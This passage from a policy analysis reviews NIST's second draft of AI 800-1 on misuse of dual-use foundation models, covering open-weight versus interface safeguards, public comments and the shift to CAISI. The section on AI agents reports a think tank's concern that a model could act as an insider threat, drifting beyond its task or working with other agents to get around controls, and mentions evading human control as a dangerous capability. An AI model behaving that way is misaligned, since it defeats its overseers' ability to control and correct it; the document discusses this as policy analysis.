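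Under Objective 5, the company with the interface can screen requests using a separate program, check its users' identities and limit what new customers can do. The company that publishes weights has to rely mostly on safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. It can supply a screening program with the weights, but each deployer decides whether to run it, and a criminal group has no reason to. The publisher should therefore ask its red team to attack the model with full access to the weights. If the team succeeds, the publisher can delay the release or offer the model through an interface instead.

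Objective 6 shows the largest difference. Say a criminal group starts using the model to break into businesses. Through the interface, the company may notice the pattern, close the group's accounts and improve the safeguards for every user at once. With public weights, the outcome depends on how the group gets access:

- If it uses a deployer's service, the deployer can monitor the requests and close the account.
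- If it shares a version modified for attacks on a hosting platform, the platform can remove that version, though people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.
- If it runs the model on its own computers, nobody can monitor its requests, cut off its access or update its safeguards.

In the first two cases, some duties have moved to other organisations. In the third, no organisation in the supply chain can do what the company could have done through the interface, though the police may still catch the group and the company can use what it learns when deciding how to release its next model.

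US AISI's suggestion to start with an interface would help this company see real use of the model while it could still withdraw it. But attackers at this stage would face safeguards that they could remove once they had the weights, so a few months with little misuse would be weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe. The company would still need its own tests of a version without safeguards.

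The first stage could also give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the model. US AISI recommends this kind of head start for highly capable models in Appendix E, on cyber misuse, but notes that organisations are often slow to install fixes and that many old systems can no longer receive them. In that appendix, however, the later stage is access for unverified users, and US AISI does not discuss whether the developer should eventually publish the weights.

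Many of the other mitigations in the two domain appendices also depend on controlled access. In Appendix D, US AISI writes that developers can manage many chemical and biological risks with basic interface restrictions and user checks. For more dangerous capabilities, it suggests verifying that users belong to a recognised institution and monitoring them more closely. In Appendix E, it recommends requiring user accounts and monitoring for suspicious patterns over time. A developer of an open-weight model cannot impose any of these measures on someone who has downloaded the weights.

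Developers can still filter dangerous material out of the training data, but this is less secure when the weights are public. US AISI notes that someone who steals the weights could train the model on the missing material, as could anyone who downloads public weights. The most robust measures are outside the model. For example, developers can work with DNA synthesis companies to improve their screening of orders. They can also look for signs of misuse in forums, news reports and security advisories, which US AISI recommends for cyber misuse "regardless of deployment strategy".

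## How commenters received the second draft and what became of it

Five organisations posted their comments on the second draft, or a summary of them, on their own websites. All five broadly supported the draft and wanted US AISI to add to it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which had submitted a joint comment in 2024, wrote again, as did the Center for AI Policy in *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). Two submissions focused on biology: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) and a one-page letter from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025), a non-profit partnership. The fifth was *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on technology and national security.

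These five organisations are probably a lopsided sample of the commenters. NIST took comments by email and through docket NIST-2025-0001 on regulations.gov, according to its *Guidelines* (2024), so it may hold many more, and the total is unknown. None of the five develops foundation models or is a trade association. The software trade group BSA (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and TechFreedom had all written about the first draft, but none appears to have posted a comment on the second. Perhaps the changes satisfied them, or perhaps they thought the guidelines no longer mattered because President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the guidelines five days into the comment period.

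Of the critics who wrote about open models in 2024, only the AI Alliance seems to have publicly assessed the second draft. The Alliance did not list the many recommendations it believes NIST adopted, but the supply-chain section and the feedback channel for open-weight models are likely examples.

### What commenters welcomed

CDT called the draft "a marked improvement". Both CDT and the Center for AI Policy praised its advice for organisations other than the initial developer. The Center for AI Policy also liked its fuller treatment of timelines across a model's life, which US AISI presents as a repeating process.

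IST disliked the same material. US AISI's diagram showed its objectives in two inner circles and the matching stages of a model's life in an outer one. US AISI took the stages from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They can overlap and need not come in order. IST proposed seven narrower stages, from data collection and model design to maintenance, so that developers could match each measure to the stage where it works best. This might help with some measures, such as filtering training data. But three of US AISI's objectives (planning, protecting the model and disclosure) can apply at every stage, and US AISI already lists three points for testing in Practice 4.1: during training, after training, and when the model becomes part of a larger system.

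CDT praised the second draft for giving more robust guidance on weighing a model's potential benefits against its risks before release, but US AISI had cut the first draft's instruction to do this. CDT may have been referring to Appendix D, where a table lists benefits alongside risks for seven kinds of chemical and biological tasks. The table could help a developer choose safeguards, but US AISI does not explain how to weigh the benefits against the risks.

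### Limits, outside experts and records

The Center for AI Policy asked US AISI to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. This would bring back the first draft's thresholds, which the Center had singled out in its 2024 comments. A company that sees its test results first can pick a limit that its model happens to meet.

US AISI could point to the risk tolerances in Practice 2.1, but a developer can consider those without committing to anything in advance. A commitment could be as simple as a company writing down, before testing, that it will not release a model that lets non-experts complete a particular dangerous task.

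CDT wanted independent experts to help write threat profiles, design tests and red-team models, and wanted independent evaluators to have access to the model before release. It accepted that developers would need protections for sensitive information. The second draft meets CDT's request only in part. US AISI recommends expert advice at several points, but mentions independence from the developer only as one factor in choosing a red team.

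CDT also asked for input from social scientists, who know more than engineers about how criminals behave or how sexual images made without consent usually spread. US AISI's call for methods that cover "technical and societal factors" already allowed for this, but it didn't name the disciplines. The request would be easy to grant, and it would be useful because a threat profile is partly a prediction of what people will try to do.

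CDT asked US AISI to explain the purpose of each record it recommends, and to urge developers to consult the people who will read it. The Center for AI Policy asked which records developers should share beyond their public reports. The draft's answer to that question is confusing. Under Practice 7.2, developers should share at least as much detail as the documentation sections describe, "as appropriate". Yet one of those sections, under Practice 6.3, includes a record of weaknesses in the company's own risk management that US AISI marks "for internal use". Stating the purpose of each record, as CDT suggested, would clear this up.

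The Center for AI Policy also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. US AISI had largely covered this in Practice 6.3, which recommends policies that "protect and reward" people who report issues related to misuse, though it would not cover employees who raise other safety concerns.

The same group's request that developers report security incidents points to a larger gap. Practice 7.3 covers verified reports of misuse, so on a plain reading, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have nothing to report under it until someone used them to cause harm. By then, other developers would have lost the chance to check their own defences.

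### Monitoring, privacy and AI agents

US AISI had told developers to protect users' privacy while monitoring for misuse. It suggested, for example, scanning for misuse automatically and having a person check what the scan flags. CDT wanted US AISI to go further and recommend techniques that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated information, and cited Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its models without reading individual conversations.

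Such a tool can reveal that a new kind of misuse is spreading. It helps less in deciding whether to close a particular account, because that usually requires looking at what the user did. US AISI's method exposes more about users but lets the company act. A developer could use both and reserve human review for flagged cases.

IST proposed a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would study the misuse they caught and missed, and why some responses failed, then update their methods and share the lessons. Practice 6.1 already calls for developers to assess their detection systems periodically, including by red-teaming. The proposal would add learning from failed responses, which testing detection alone would not reveal.

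IST's other main concern was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It warned that when many agents act on one another's output, the link between what the original deployer intended and what eventually happens weakens, and so does anyone's liability. It also suggested treating the model itself as a possible insider threat, meaning an agent with legitimate access that drifts beyond its task or even works with other agents to get around controls. In Practice 3.1, US AISI uses the term for a person, such as an employee who helps an attacker.

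Loss of control does not fit easily into guidelines on deliberate misuse, because there may be no human wrongdoer. The Center for AI Policy suggested the neater solution of leaving the scope alone and writing a companion document on misalignment and loss of control. However, the definition of a dual-use foundation model gives IST's view some support, because it lists evading human control among the dangerous abilities. US AISI therefore counted this ability as a reason to worry about a model, but gave advice only for cases where a person exploits it.

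### Biological risk

Appendix D was the best-received part of the draft. EBRC called it "reasonable and thorough" and suggested only that the tasks in its table be paired with ways of testing them, or that the table mark where tests are still needed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also praised the appendix but suggested more changes.

| Johns Hopkins request | Already in the second draft | Still missing |
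|---|---|---|
| Study how well safeguards reduce risk | Get evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it | A study design |
| Discourage tests that involve making dangerous, transmissible agents | Organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes | A recommendation against such tests |
| Test whether general models help people misuse specialised biological models | The table lists guiding people in the use of such models as a task to measure | A method of testing it |
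| Protect sensitive findings that developers share privately | Share some findings only with a limited group | Security standards for those findings |
| Warn about the revival of extinct pathogens | Scenarios include known transmissible agents; severity includes a lack of medical countermeasures | Any mention of extinct pathogens |
| Link mitigations to levels of harm | Stricter access for more harmful kinds of capability | Links to the level of risk a developer has estimated |

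The request about dangerous tests is the strongest. US AISI writes in Appendix D that laboratory work closely matching the real task typically gives the most reliable evidence, so a conscientious developer might try it. Johns Hopkins pointed out that such work risks an accident and leaves behind instructions for misuse. Because harmless substitutes are available, US AISI would lose little by advising against such work outright.

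Johns Hopkins suggested studying safeguards by adding groups to an uplift study, each using a version of the model with different protections. This would take more resources. One more group of the same size would have raised the number of participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues from 153 to about 230, and that trial was already too small to settle its main question. Red-teaming a model with and without its safeguards, which US AISI recommends in Practice 4.2, provides similar information with fewer resources.

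The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) had asked US AISI either to cover accidental harm, or to make clear in the title and text that the guidelines cover only deliberate misuse and write a separate document on accidents. US AISI states in a footnote to the second draft that the draft does not cover accidental harm, but says in Appendix D that organisations may consider unintentional harm by researchers without enough safety expertise. Johns Hopkins then asked it to expand that sentence, citing the example of a model that gives instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

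CDT was content with the exclusion, partly because many of the same steps, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards, also reduce other risks. That seems right for the main text, but the sentence in Appendix D contradicts the footnote, so US AISI would have to change one of them.

The two biology groups disagreed most over specialised models, which are trained on biological data and can, for example, predict a protein's structure or design a new one. Johns Hopkins argued that the largest of them already count as dual-use foundation models and asked US AISI to cover them explicitly in the guidelines, with a separate section or labels showing which practices apply. EBRC thought that the most threatening models might fall outside the definition and that they deserved their own report. EBRC added in its summary, *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), that US AISI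 should work with scientists on mitigations designed for these tools.

Whether Johns Hopkins is right about the definition depends on how one reads the requirement that a model be useful "across a wide range of contexts", since a large model might handle many problems in biology and nothing else. The text gives more support to EBRC's approach. US AISI acknowledges in Appendix D that specialised models are an important source of risk, but says that testing them typically involves other methods. Much of its advice, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, assumes a model that people talk to. US AISI had asked for information on the safety of chemical and biological models in October 2024. Cross-referencing any resulting guidance in NIST AI 800-1, as Johns Hopkins wanted, would have been a reasonable compromise.

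### Open models

Commenters wrote much less about open weights in 2025 than in 2024. The Center for AI Policy made the clearest request, asking for an appendix with examples of deployment strategies at different levels of access and openness. Mozilla had asked for something similar in 2024. US AISI had supplied parts of this, with a list of distribution channels in the glossary and advice in Appendix B on releasing a model in stages, but had not set out which risks and safeguards go with each level.

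An appendix like this could have satisfied both sides of the earlier dispute. Developers of open models would have learned which practices apply to them, and people worried about open release would have seen plainly which protections disappear at each step.

### From US AISI to CAISI

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy of removing barriers to American AI. NIST did not withdraw the draft. It updated its announcement on 4 February and kept inviting comments until the March deadline. US AISI had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation left in place, so NIST still had a legal basis for finishing the work.

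The revocation did remove one reason for companies to take notice of the guidelines, which was that they might be linked to mandatory reports on red-team tests. IST argued that following such guidelines could pay for itself by preventing lawsuits, attracting investors and helping companies win government contracts. It cited a report by the consultancy Bain, which found that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled the profit impact of their AI work. This is weak evidence that the practices cause the profits, since well-run companies may be better at both responsible AI and making money from AI.

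On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The change of direction was smaller than his language suggested, since CAISI was still to write voluntary guidelines and test models for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the subjects of the draft's Appendices D and E.

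NIST does not appear to have published a final version of NIST AI 800-1 by December 2026. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024, updated March 2026) described it as an active initiative as of August 2025. TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), an unofficial tracker, listed it as a draft in an entry added that September. The 2025 requests have had no visible effect on the text, and companies that want to use the guidelines have only a draft that NIST meant to revise. NIST has given no public reason for the delay.

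### What CAISI published instead

CAISI has continued the 800 series with narrower documents, mostly about measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary, like those of NIST AI 800-1. NIST's *New Report* introduces NIST AI 800-3, which is about using statistical models to draw sounder conclusions from such tests. Both documents develop a subject from Objective 4 and Appendix C of NIST AI 800-1, though this does not show that CAISI drew on that text.

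NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026) is closer to Objective 6. An unofficial reference page, *NIST AI 600-1*, describes it as the first federal report to map the gaps in monitoring AI after deployment, with human factors as the biggest blind spot. When a developer should delay or withhold a model is not the stated subject of any of the three.

NIST also asked for information on how to secure AI agents, a topic IST had wanted it to take up. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the responses from March 2026 and found that the most common requests included giving each agent its own identity, limiting it to the access it needs, and monitoring it so that its actions can be reversed. Companies use similar controls to guard against human insiders, which is also why US AISI had recommended limiting employees' access to model weights in the second draft.

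### Federal policy on open weights

The White House took a clearer position on open models than US AISI had. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, it encouraged their development, arguing that they help start-ups and researchers and could become global standards. Like the second draft, the plan left developers to decide whether to release a model openly, but it emphasized the benefits of release.
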